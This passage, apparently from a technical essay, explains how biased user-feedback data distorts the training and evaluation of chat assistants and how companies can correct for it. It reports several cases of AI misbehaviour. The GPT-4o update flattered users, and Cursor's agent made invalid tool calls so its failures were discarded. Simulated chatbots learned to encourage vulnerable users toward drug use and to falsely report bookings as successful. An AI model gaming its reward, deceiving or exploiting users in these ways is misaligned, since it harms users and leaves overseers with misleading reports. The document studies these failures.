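When a product shows several items, their order also affects the feedback, as it does with search results. In 2017, Thorsten Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel proposed a correction for search engines that weights each click by 1 divided by the chance that a user looks at the clicked result's position.

For example, suppose that everyone looks at the first suggestion and 40% look at the third. Suggestion A appears 1,000 times in first place and appeals to 10% of those who see it, so it gets 100 clicks. Suggestion B appears 1,000 times in third place and appeals to 20% of those who see it, but it is seen only 400 times, so it gets 80 clicks. Dividing B's clicks by 0.4 gives 200, which correctly makes B twice as appealing as A. The company can estimate the 40% by randomly swapping suggestions between positions and comparing the clicks. The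 correction fails if people also click the first suggestion because they trust the system to put the best one first, since position then affects what they choose as well as what they see.

Yin and colleagues noticed that Cici's users favoured the first suggestion, so they kept only clicks on the second or third. They treated a suggestion above the clicked one as rejected, because a user who clicked the second suggestion had probably seen the first.

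Whether this works depends on how the system orders its suggestions. Suppose 1,000 users see both A and B, and 600 of them prefer A. If the order is random, the filter keeps 300 clicks on A and 200 on B, which is the correct ratio. If A always comes first, the filter discards all 600 clicks on A and keeps the 400 on B, so the reward model learns that B always wins. Cici's model writes its three suggestions as an ordered list, so it may well tend to put certain kinds of suggestions first. The final system raised the click rate by 34% over the original, but that figure reflects many changes, so it does not show whether the filter removed the bias.

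### Users choose what to ask

Importance weights correct for which answers the earlier model gave, but not for who asked the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that users' aims confound reward models, because a person's aim affects both what they ask and which answer they prefer. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and like jargon.

Even a reward model that is given each user's aim needs every kind of user to have some chance of judging every combination of relevant features, such as topic and tone. This requirement is positivity for each kind of user, which the researchers call overlap.

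They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two halves. In one half, people asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, and the dataset counts the less harmful one as preferred. The original data do not show which answers to the provocative prompts were more helpful, or which answers to the ordinary prompts were less harmful, but other researchers had added synthetic labels for these cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treated helpfulness and harmlessness as the aims of two kinds of user. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the prompt matched the user's aim. They told every reward model what the aim was, and compared three designs:

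- The basic design takes the aim as an extra input.
- The two-headed design processes the text in a shared network and then scores it separately for each aim.
- The adversarial design also trains the shared network to remove information that would reveal the aim.

The table shows how often each design predicted the preferred answer.

| Training prompts that matched the user's aim | Basic, mismatched test cases | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
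|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With no overlap, every design was only slightly better than guessing on mismatched cases, and the more sophisticated designs did no better than the basic one. Accuracy on matched cases was highest under this same condition, so a company that tested its reward model on more data of the kind it had trained on would see no problem. The adversarial design gained five points when just a tenth of the comparisons were replaced with mismatched ones. The problem is harder in practice because companies usually have to guess their users' aims.

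Features of the answers can be too closely linked as well. In a second experiment, the researchers used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the better answer as the one with the higher total when truthfulness counted for a quarter and following instructions for three quarters. A reward model can learn this balance only from pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences in the two scores follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, such pairs make up

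1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

of the data. That is 50% with no correlation, 30% with a correlation of 0.6, and 14% with 0.9. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on these conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. On pairs like those in the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this is a realistic problem. In principle, enough data would solve it, because some informative pairs remain.

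Users may also stop asking for things that the assistant does badly. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 advice conversations are about legal problems and satisfy only 20% of users, while the other 3,000 satisfy 60%. Overall satisfaction with advice is 50%. If the number of legal conversations falls by three quarters the next month because users have given up, satisfaction rises to 57% even though no answer has improved. The company can correct for this by giving each topic the weight it had in the first month, as long as some people still ask legal questions and those people resemble the ones who stopped. If nobody asks any more, the company gets no new ratings of legal advice and cannot tell whether a later model has become good at it.

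## What happens when a model is trained on the feedback its predecessor drew?

A model changes the feedback it receives when, for example, users give up on legal questions. Training also changes the feedback, because it makes whatever raised recorded approval more common in the next model's answers. This includes anything that made satisfied users more likely to give feedback or annoyed users less likely to. Medical studies have no close parallel, because illnesses don't change in response to how completely hospitals record them.

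Deploying a model can change the data that people later collect, an effect researchers call performative prediction. Retraining on the new data may not end the problem, because the retrained model changes the data again (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

### Old response rates, new model

Of the same 4,000 advice users, half receive a plain answer, which satisfies 55% of them, and half receive a warm answer, which satisfies 45%. Satisfied users respond 2% of the time after either answer. Dissatisfied users respond 6% of the time after a plain answer and 3% after a warm one.

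Suppose the company surveys a random sample and correctly learns that half of its advice users are satisfied. Its 40 approvals and 87 disapprovals then imply response rates of 2% for satisfied users and 4.35% for dissatisfied ones. Weighting the feedback by these rates gives the right satisfaction rate for the earlier model. But it reduces the weight of every disapproval by the same factor, so warm answers still score higher than plain ones. Training with the same penalty as before (β = 0.2) produces a model that gives warm answers 81% of the time.

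| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Warm answers | 50% | 81% |
| Users truly satisfied | 50% | 47% |
| Approvals and disapprovals | 40 and 87 | 38 and 74 |
| Share of ratings that approve | 31% | 34% |
| Estimate corrected with the old response rates | 50% | 52% |

The new model satisfies fewer people, yet the raw and corrected satisfaction figures both rise. Because more of its answers are warm, only 3.5% of dissatisfied users now respond, but the company still assumes 4.35%.

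The company's only warning would be that its weights added up to about 3,600 conversations instead of 4,000. It could tell from this that people were responding differently, but not which people. If dissatisfied users had become less likely to give feedback, 47% of users would be satisfied. If satisfied users had become less likely to give it, the figure would be 57%.

Feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude may have shifted in a similar way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. The share of such conversations grew, even within the topics where they were most common. This may be because newer models fail less often at basic tasks, so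 users complain less about those failures and other conversations make up more of the feedback. New releases may also change who uses Claude and who rates it. The researchers could not separate these explanations from a real change in the conversations.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues used the hearts users gave to answers to train a new model, then deployed that model to users. They trained their reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

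Han and colleagues then tested whether the score could predict how users would respond to a new version of the assistant. Ten versions answered the same 10,000 prompts, and they compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. They conclude that the score is useful for deciding which versions to release, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

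The correlation shows that the reward model predicts hearts, but it doesn't measure what users who sent none thought. If a new version made satisfied users more likely to send hearts without satisfying anyone more, the score and the live heart rate could both rise, and the correlation would stay high. The researchers also hadn't trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the test does not show how reliable the score is once a model is trained to raise it.

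Next they trained two versions with hearts as part of the reward and compared them with a third trained without them. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in average predicted score | | +18% | +33% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
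| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% intervals are 19% to 37% for this gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one, so chance could explain why the scores rose more than the hearts did. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original assistant's answer about 56% of the time.

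Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. But if farewells remained twice as likely to receive a heart, the extra ones would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points gained.

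The more cheerful tone probably did more to increase hearts. They increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. We can't tell from the live test how many of the extra hearts came from greater satisfaction. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness.

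### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

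OpenAI was more cautious about the cause in a longer account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. One example was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

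*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reported that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on thumbs reactions, which gives thumbs a larger role than the company's longer account does. Measuring their effect would require training the same update without them, and OpenAI reported no such comparison. The wider research has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational and says it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

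According to OpenAI's account of its testing, a small number of users tried the update in a randomised comparison before the launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. The comparison used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns, so OpenAI tested the model partly on the same kind of ratings it had used in training. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but a model's flattery can still affect how likely they are to complain.

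### How Cursor's model got its failures discarded

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on live use much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company releases a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools, such as commands that read a file, and Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never brought a negative reward.

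Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 70. If it makes broken calls on 20 of the 30 it fails, the company discards those 20 and records 70 successes in 80 tasks, or 88%, even though the agent has not completed any more tasks. Inverse probability weighting could not correct this, because a discarded failure has no chance of being in the data. Cursor solved the problem by counting the broken calls as negative examples.

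A second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never began to favour editing again, so without a change the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that share, and changed the reward.

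Cursor has also used the same incentive deliberately. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained a model that suggests code as people type. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

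0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Users benefited from fewer interruptions, which was the aim. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate might have thought the model had become much better at writing code.

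### When fresh feedback corrects the errors

Jackson and colleagues argue that frequent training on real use also makes it easier to catch a model gaming its reward, because people with work to do notice when something is wrong, whereas cheating in a simulation just raises the score. In live tests of Composer, users kept 2.3% more of its edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The researchers acknowledge that their argument depends on whether the "reward truly captures what users want". Kept edits are a better sign of what users want than a friendly reply, but users also keep code with security holes they haven't noticed.

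Other experiments support the case for fresh data. When Wolf and colleagues trained an assistant against a reward model built from a single round of comparisons, the assistant's true score eventually collapsed as it drifted further from the original. When they collected new comparisons each round, the reward model's scores stayed closer to the true ones, and the true score did not collapse. The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original assistant worked best, because an assistant that had learned to exploit the reward model seldom recovered. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared training a video recommendation system on users' direct reactions with training it on a reward model's predictions. Training on direct reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, and training on the predictions raised it by 0.54%. The difference is small, and watch time measures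 engagement rather than benefit.

These results concern errors in predicting feedback. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the same large model judged every pair of answers, so no judgments were missing and the standard for judging stayed the same. Fresh comparisons could then correct the smaller reward model wherever its predictions about new answers were wrong.

New ratings do not help when the feedback favours the wrong answer. In the two-round example, they would again show 35% approval for warm answers and 29% for plain ones. If the company penalised drift from the latest model in each round, the share of warm answers would rise from 50% to 81% after the first round and 95% after the second.

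Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a mathematical account of when repeated retraining settles down. Suppose a site predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. For video x, the average watch time is

s(x) + β(x) × h(x),

where h is the current prediction, β(x) is the strength of its influence (unrelated to the training penalty β), and s is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the prediction. Retraining replaces h with this new average. If s = 1, β = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2. In general they approach s/(1 − β), whatever the starting point, as long as β is between −1 and 1. A penalty on large predictions can make the process settle even when β is larger.

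Hardt also shows that changes in how often each kind of case appears do no harm, as long as every kind keeps appearing and the model can fit each one separately. This supports retraining, but two limits matter for chat feedback. First, influence may differ between items. A video with s = 1 and no influence settles at 1, while a worse one with s = 0.8 and β = 0.5 settles at 1.6, so the worse video ranks higher. Second, s describes the recorded outcome. If warm answers always discourage complaints, retraining will converge on a stable signal that includes that effect.

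### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about such loops in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions in the prompt and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company could not detect this from the average rating.

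The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. In a booking setting, where users could not see that a booking had failed, the chatbot learned to report success. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

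Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the work to 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They made half the users exploitable and compared how harmfully each model treated the two groups. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). Larger models exploited users more when acting as a general-purpose chatbot that gave advice about risky behaviour (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Telling larger models that they were therapists made them more careful, but they were also better at detecting from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval.

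Safety training gave some protection in the therapy setting, where two models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this protection to their training method, which compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and so can reinforce only what the model already tends to write. Williams and colleagues instead picked the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large pool, which can bring rare harmful answers into training. Both studies used language models to play the users, so they show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real users would give it.

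### Approval and benefit

The simulated users rated every conversation, so none of the harm came from missing ratings. The ratings accurately recorded what users liked, but some users liked things that were bad for them. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the problem is not biased sampling. Suppose warm advice satisfies 60% of users but helps only 40%, while plain advice satisfies 50% and helps 50%. With perfect weights, the company would correctly estimate satisfaction at 60% and 50% and still train its model to give the warm advice.

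Experiments with real people suggest that this is a practical problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. People rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more, but the answers left them less willing to repair the relationship. Selective feedback is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers asked all participants, not just those who chose to give feedback.

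The Claude ratings suggest the same pattern, with more uncertainty. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The data include only people who chose to rate, so satisfied users may simply have been more likely to leave a rating after such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such distortion. This neither substantially increased nor substantially reduced the share of problematic answers, so a reward model need not fully reproduce the preference found in users' ratings.

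After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when people come to regret what they did. In the Claude data, users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had acted on the assistant's advice or moral judgements, often with signs of regret. But they gave more than average to conversations in which they had come to believe something false. Asking those users again a month later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

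## How wrong could the conclusions be if the bias cannot be removed?

Some bias will remain after every correction, because κ, the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to that of satisfied users, cannot be estimated from the ratings. A company can still find out how much κ matters through sensitivity analysis, which means repeating its calculations with different values of κ and noting where the conclusion changes. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends making sensitivity analysis mandatory in trial reports, since patients who drop out leave similar gaps in the data.

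### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious analysis assumes nothing about silent users. In pattern 2 of the running example, 88 of 10,000 users approved and 156 disapproved. Satisfaction would be 0.9% if all 9,756 silent users were dissatisfied and 98.4% if they were all satisfied. This range includes the true figure, 68%, but also almost every other possible figure.

Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They say that satisfaction is partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data would confine it to a range rather than a single value. The range is as wide as the share of users who stayed silent, so adding more users with the same habits would not narrow it, and neither would weighting by topic. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide.

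Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated the total margin of error for a US election poll with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of 1.4%. Nearly all the precision of the poll's estimate came from assumptions about people who didn't respond. By the usual method, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about non-respondents, he had 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that his support among non-respondents was between 30% and 70% reduced the margin to 19.7 points. Assuming that it was no higher than among respondents, and at most 10 points lower, gave an estimate of 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

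Worst-case bounds are more useful when little data is missing. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses them to estimate how well a different way of assigning papers to reviewers would have worked. For assignments the old system could never have made, it fills in the lowest possible rating to get the lower bound and the highest to get the upper bound. A chat company can do the same for answers its earlier model never wrote. In the earlier example, where the new model asks a question 30% of the time, this gave a range of 37.5% to 67.5%, which might be narrow enough to rule out a release.

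### Varying the response ratio

The upper limit of 98.4% requires every dissatisfied user to have responded, which would put κ at roughly 100. Few people would find that plausible, so the next table uses more moderate values, with the same κ for both topics.

| Assumed κ | Coding users satisfied | Advice users satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 73% | 40% | 60% |
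| 3 (the truth) | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 84% | 57% | 73% |
| 5 | 87% | 63% | 77% |

The conclusion that most users are dissatisfied, which the raw ratings (36% approving) seemed to support, is fragile. Overall satisfaction passes 50% at a tipping point of about κ = 1.3, so the conclusion fails if dissatisfied users are just 30% more likely to respond than satisfied users. The company could be confident that most users were satisfied only if κ was at least about 1.7, allowing for chance error in 244 ratings.

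The same ratings support much more strongly the conclusion that coding satisfies more users than advice does. The order would reverse only if κ for advice were over four times κ for coding. A company deciding which topic needs work could act on this without knowing either value of κ.

The National Research Council describes several ways to report such results. A company could give a range, such as 60% to 73% for κ between 2 and 4. Including chance error widens the range to about 53% to 78%, and collecting more ratings would remove only that extra width. The company could instead report the tipping point and treat the conclusion as uncertain if a plausible κ would overturn it. If it has reliable grounds for its beliefs about κ, it could also average over them, as the Bayesian models discussed earlier do. The council notes that statisticians have not agreed on how to turn the results into a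 single decision.

For data with more features than topic, a selection model does the same job. *Incorporating prior beliefs about selection bias into the analysis of randomized trials* traces this approach to Robins, Rotnitzky, Scharfstein and colleagues, who developed it around 2000. In its simplest form,

log(P(R=0 | x, Y) / P(R=1 | x, Y)) = h(x) + α × Y.

The left side is the log-odds that a user stays silent. The analyst chooses α, the difference in these log-odds between satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same x. If α is zero, feedback is missing at random. At the low response rates of chat products, e^α nearly equals κ. Given α, the data determine h, because the weights must add up to the number of conversations. For coding in pattern 2, the right α gives each approval a weight of 100 and each disapproval a weight of 33. This is inverse probability weighting with weights that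 depend on the user's opinion, and the analyst repeats it for each plausible α.

Analysts can instead assume a difference in satisfaction between silent users and responders. Intuition about this difference can be badly wrong when few people respond, even though it may seem easier to judge. In pattern 2, 36% of responders and 69% of silent users are satisfied. An analyst who allowed for a gap of up to 10 points, thinking that was generous, would get a range of 36% to 46%.

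### Choosing a plausible range

A sensitivity analysis is only as informative as the range of assumptions it tests. Morandi and Viswanathan thought κ was probably between 1.4 and 4.6, based on general experience with feedback buttons. For pattern 2, that range implies satisfaction between 52% and 76%. But the range should depend on how users give feedback. For the written follow-ups in WildChat, for example, κ could be around 36.

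A company can also use its records as a benchmark for κ. In pattern 2, advice users respond 2.9 times as often as coding users. If opinion affects responding no more than topic does, κ is between 1/2.9 and 2.9, and satisfaction is between 23% and 67%. The true value is just outside this range, which shows that a hidden influence can be stronger than a recorded one.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes how analysts at the travel company Booking.com used a benchmark of this kind when estimating the effect of cross-selling. The effect remained positive when they allowed for a hidden variable as influential as a recorded variable of intermediate strength, but could have been negative in the most extreme scenario. The analysis also helped them explain to managers how much the result depended on assumptions.

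The bias from a hidden variable depends on how strongly it is related to the outcome, how strongly it is related to selection, and how closely those two effects align. The time of day, for example, might strongly affect who rates an answer, but it causes no bias if satisfaction is the same at all hours. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) recommends measuring all three quantities for each recorded variable. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) found that a hidden variable as influential as one of its recorded variables could have accounted for its whole estimate, but would cause far less bias if the two effects were only weakly aligned.

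Assuming the direction of the bias can narrow the range a great deal, but it is risky. In the Norwegian survey described earlier, Dutz and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds of 30% to 83% for employment before the lockdown, which contained the true figure of 57%. They then assumed, as Heckman's model had predicted, that nonparticipants were more likely to have jobs than participants. This and similar assumptions narrowed the ranges for all six outcomes they studied, but none of the narrower ranges contained the true value.

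### Rosenbaum bounds and E-values

Rosenbaum bounds, used in other fields, limit how much hidden differences between people can affect who receives a treatment. Their parameter Γ sounds similar to κ but measures something different. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes Γ as the largest factor by which the odds of treatment may differ between two people with identical records. For feedback, responding takes the place of treatment, so if Γ is 3, κ can be anywhere from 1/3 to 3 and satisfaction in pattern 2 is between 22% and 68%. These bounds suit a company that suspects hidden differences but does not know whether they favour approval or disapproval. If it knows that annoyed users respond more, varying κ directly gives a narrower range.

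The E-value addresses confounding, which occurs when a hidden factor influences both a treatment and its outcome. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, illustrate it with a study of infant feeding. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those fed only breast milk, but the study had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by at most 4 and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could account for a factor of at most

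4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6.

Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a ratio of 2.4. The E-value is how strong both associations would have to be, if they were equal, to explain the whole result. For an observed risk ratio RR greater than 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In this case the E-value is 7.2. For the lower end of the study's confidence interval, a ratio of 1.8, it is 3.0.

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, extended the idea to selection bias. Their version involves four associations, because the hidden factor can be related to the outcome and to selection in each of the two groups. The minimum for all four, if they are equal, is

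√RR + √(RR − √RR).

Selection bias could fully explain an observed risk ratio of 3 if each of the associations that produce the bias had a risk ratio of about 2.9. The required value was 16.6 for a Brazilian study that linked Zika infection in pregnancy to babies born with small heads but missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Selection alone would be very unlikely to produce so strong a link.

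E-values have drawn several objections. The formula uses only the risk ratio, so two studies with the same result get the same E-value even if one adjusted for far more variables. VanderWeele and Ding agree that readers have to consider what a study adjusted for. The E-value also assumes the greatest bias that associations of a given strength could produce, and a rare hidden factor would cause less. They accept this limitation because it lets them avoid assumptions about the hidden factor. An older complaint is that analysts choose assumptions that make a result look robust, and they think the E-value prevents this because it leaves nothing to choose. But someone still has to judge whether a value of 3 is large, and that judgement is as subjective as choosing a range for κ.

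E-values are a poor fit for most feedback data. If the assistant varies its answers to a prompt at random, no hidden factor determines which answer a user sees, so there is no confounding to assess. Smith and VanderWeele's measure is more relevant, but they assume odds ratios approximate risk ratios, which is true only for rare outcomes. Suppose 90% of ratings for one answer are approving, compared with 75% for another. Counting approvals gives a risk ratio of 1.2 and a selection-bias value of 1.4, while counting disapprovals in the same data gives 2.5 for both. Working with odds avoids this inconsistency.

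A conclusion about whether answers are correct, rather than whether users like them, needs a second assumption. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) derives bounds that allow for selection, confounding and wrongly recorded outcomes together. For coding in pattern 2, a company might assume that κ is between 2 and 4, and that 5% to 20% of satisfied users have overlooked a fault. If every dissatisfied user received faulty code, 58% to 80% of the code would be correct, while 73% to 84% of users would be satisfied.

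### Tipping points for rankings

When a company trains a reward model, the important question is whether one answer to a prompt is better than another. Suppose that answer a has 90 approvals and 10 disapprovals, and answer b has 75 and 25. The odds of approval are 9 to 1 for a and 3 to 1 for b, so the observed odds ratio is 3. Selection divides each answer's true odds by its κ, and therefore

true odds ratio = 3 × κ(a) / κ(b).

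The ranking reverses only if b's response ratio is more than three times a's. Epidemiologists have similar methods for logistic regression. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (Chung and Lin, 2023) builds an index from the chance of selection at each combination of outcome and recorded characteristics, and plots how different values of the index would change the results of a Taiwanese health survey.

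The table gives tipping points for several comparisons. The last column uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio.

| Higher-rated answer (approvals–disapprovals) | Lower-rated answer | Ratio of κ that reverses the ranking | Ratio allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 75–25 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 97–3 | 87–13 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 55–45 | 45–55 | 1.5 | Chance alone could explain the gap |
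| 9,000–1,000 | 8,700–1,300 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 18–33 (warm advice) | 22–54 (plain advice) | 1.3 | Chance alone could explain the gap |

A gap of ten percentage points is much more robust near 100% than near 50%. The fourth comparison has 20,000 ratings and a very clear statistical result, but a modest difference in who responds would reverse it. In the last comparison, from the earlier advice example, κ is twice as high for the plain answer, so the ranking is wrong.

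Most answers in a real dataset have one rating or none, so the company would have to use the reward model's scores instead. A gap of g between two scores has a tipping point of e^g. If the company thinks κ could differ by a factor of up to M between two answers, it can flag every pair with a score gap smaller than log M. For example, if score gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, it would flag 10% of pairs for M = 1.2, 36% for M = 2, and 54% for M = 3. It could then give those pairs less weight or have people check them.

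### Small errors add up in training

Checking pairs one at a time misses errors that many pairs share. Suppose each of five stylistic features, such as a compliment or a friendly goodbye, lowers κ by a factor of 1.2. The reward model adds the errors together when an answer has all five features, even though few comparisons seem at risk because most pairs in the data differ in only one. With the same training penalty as in earlier examples (β = 0.2), an assistant that was originally equally likely to write such an answer or an equally good one without these features would become 95 times as likely to write the one with them.

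Reward models may also exaggerate patterns in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train four reward models, looking for superficial features more common in preferred answers. It concluded that preference models often rely on such features more than people's choices justify.

Even errors that average out to zero are a problem, because training favors overrated answers. Suppose an assistant writes 16 equally good answers to a prompt, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by 0.53 on average, the same error that results when κ is too low by a factor of 1.7.

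A company should therefore also test how its assumptions affect the trained assistant. In the advice example, it could assume several different ratios of κ for plain answers to κ for warm ones, correct the scores under each ratio, and train a model on each set of corrected scores.

| Assumed ratio (plain κ / warm κ) | Warm answers after training | Users truly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 47% |
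| 1.2 | 63% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 (the truth) | 12% | 54% |

The company would not know the figures in the last column. But it would see that assumptions between 1 and 2 produce very different assistants, so it could not determine from these ratings how warm the assistant should be.

If a chat company has to decide anyway, it could choose the assistant that does best under the least favourable assumption in its range. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies a similar problem, choosing treatments when hidden factors may have affected the odds of past treatment by up to an amount that policymakers set according to their beliefs. This strategy would protect the company against the worst mistakes, but it would also favour answers whose κ is well known over better answers whose κ is uncertain.

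### Few published examples

Sensitivity analyses of real preference data are hard to find. Frauen and colleagues leave sensitivity analysis and partial identification for preference data to future research, and call the question of how to adapt sensitivity analysis to language model evaluation "largely open." Kobalczyk and van der Schaar question whether typical preference data meet the assumption of no hidden confounders, and know of no earlier AI alignment work that addresses confounding from users' own characteristics.

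Morandi and Viswanathan came close when they tried values of κ up to 30, but only on simulated users. Frauen and colleagues also describe research that treats a model's underlying goals as partially identified, because many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. That research starts from the model's behaviour, so it does not address who gave feedback.

Justifying a range for κ is much harder than doing the calculations, because it requires some evidence about users who would normally stay silent. The table of κ values for pattern 2 needed only four counts and the number of conversations on each topic.

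## Can feedback be gathered so that less correction is needed?

A company can get evidence about silent users by asking some of them what they thought. If it picks them at random, it knows each user's chance of being asked and does not have to estimate it. The table compares this design with four others. None of the five makes users notice more faults, so the company would still need audits by careful checkers.

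| Design | What it improves | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users at random | Ratings no longer come only from volunteers | Interruptions | Some people ignore the request |
| Following up a random part of those who ignored it | Reluctant people count too | Repeated contact, perhaps payment | Some people never answer |
| Combining random ratings with predictions | Less chance error | Running a grader on every conversation | Any bias in the random ratings |
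| Randomising which answers users see | Ratings cover more kinds of answers | Some users get worse answers | Kinds of answers that nobody tried |
| Paying a panel | Groups missing from the product's users take part | Wages | Artificial tasks |

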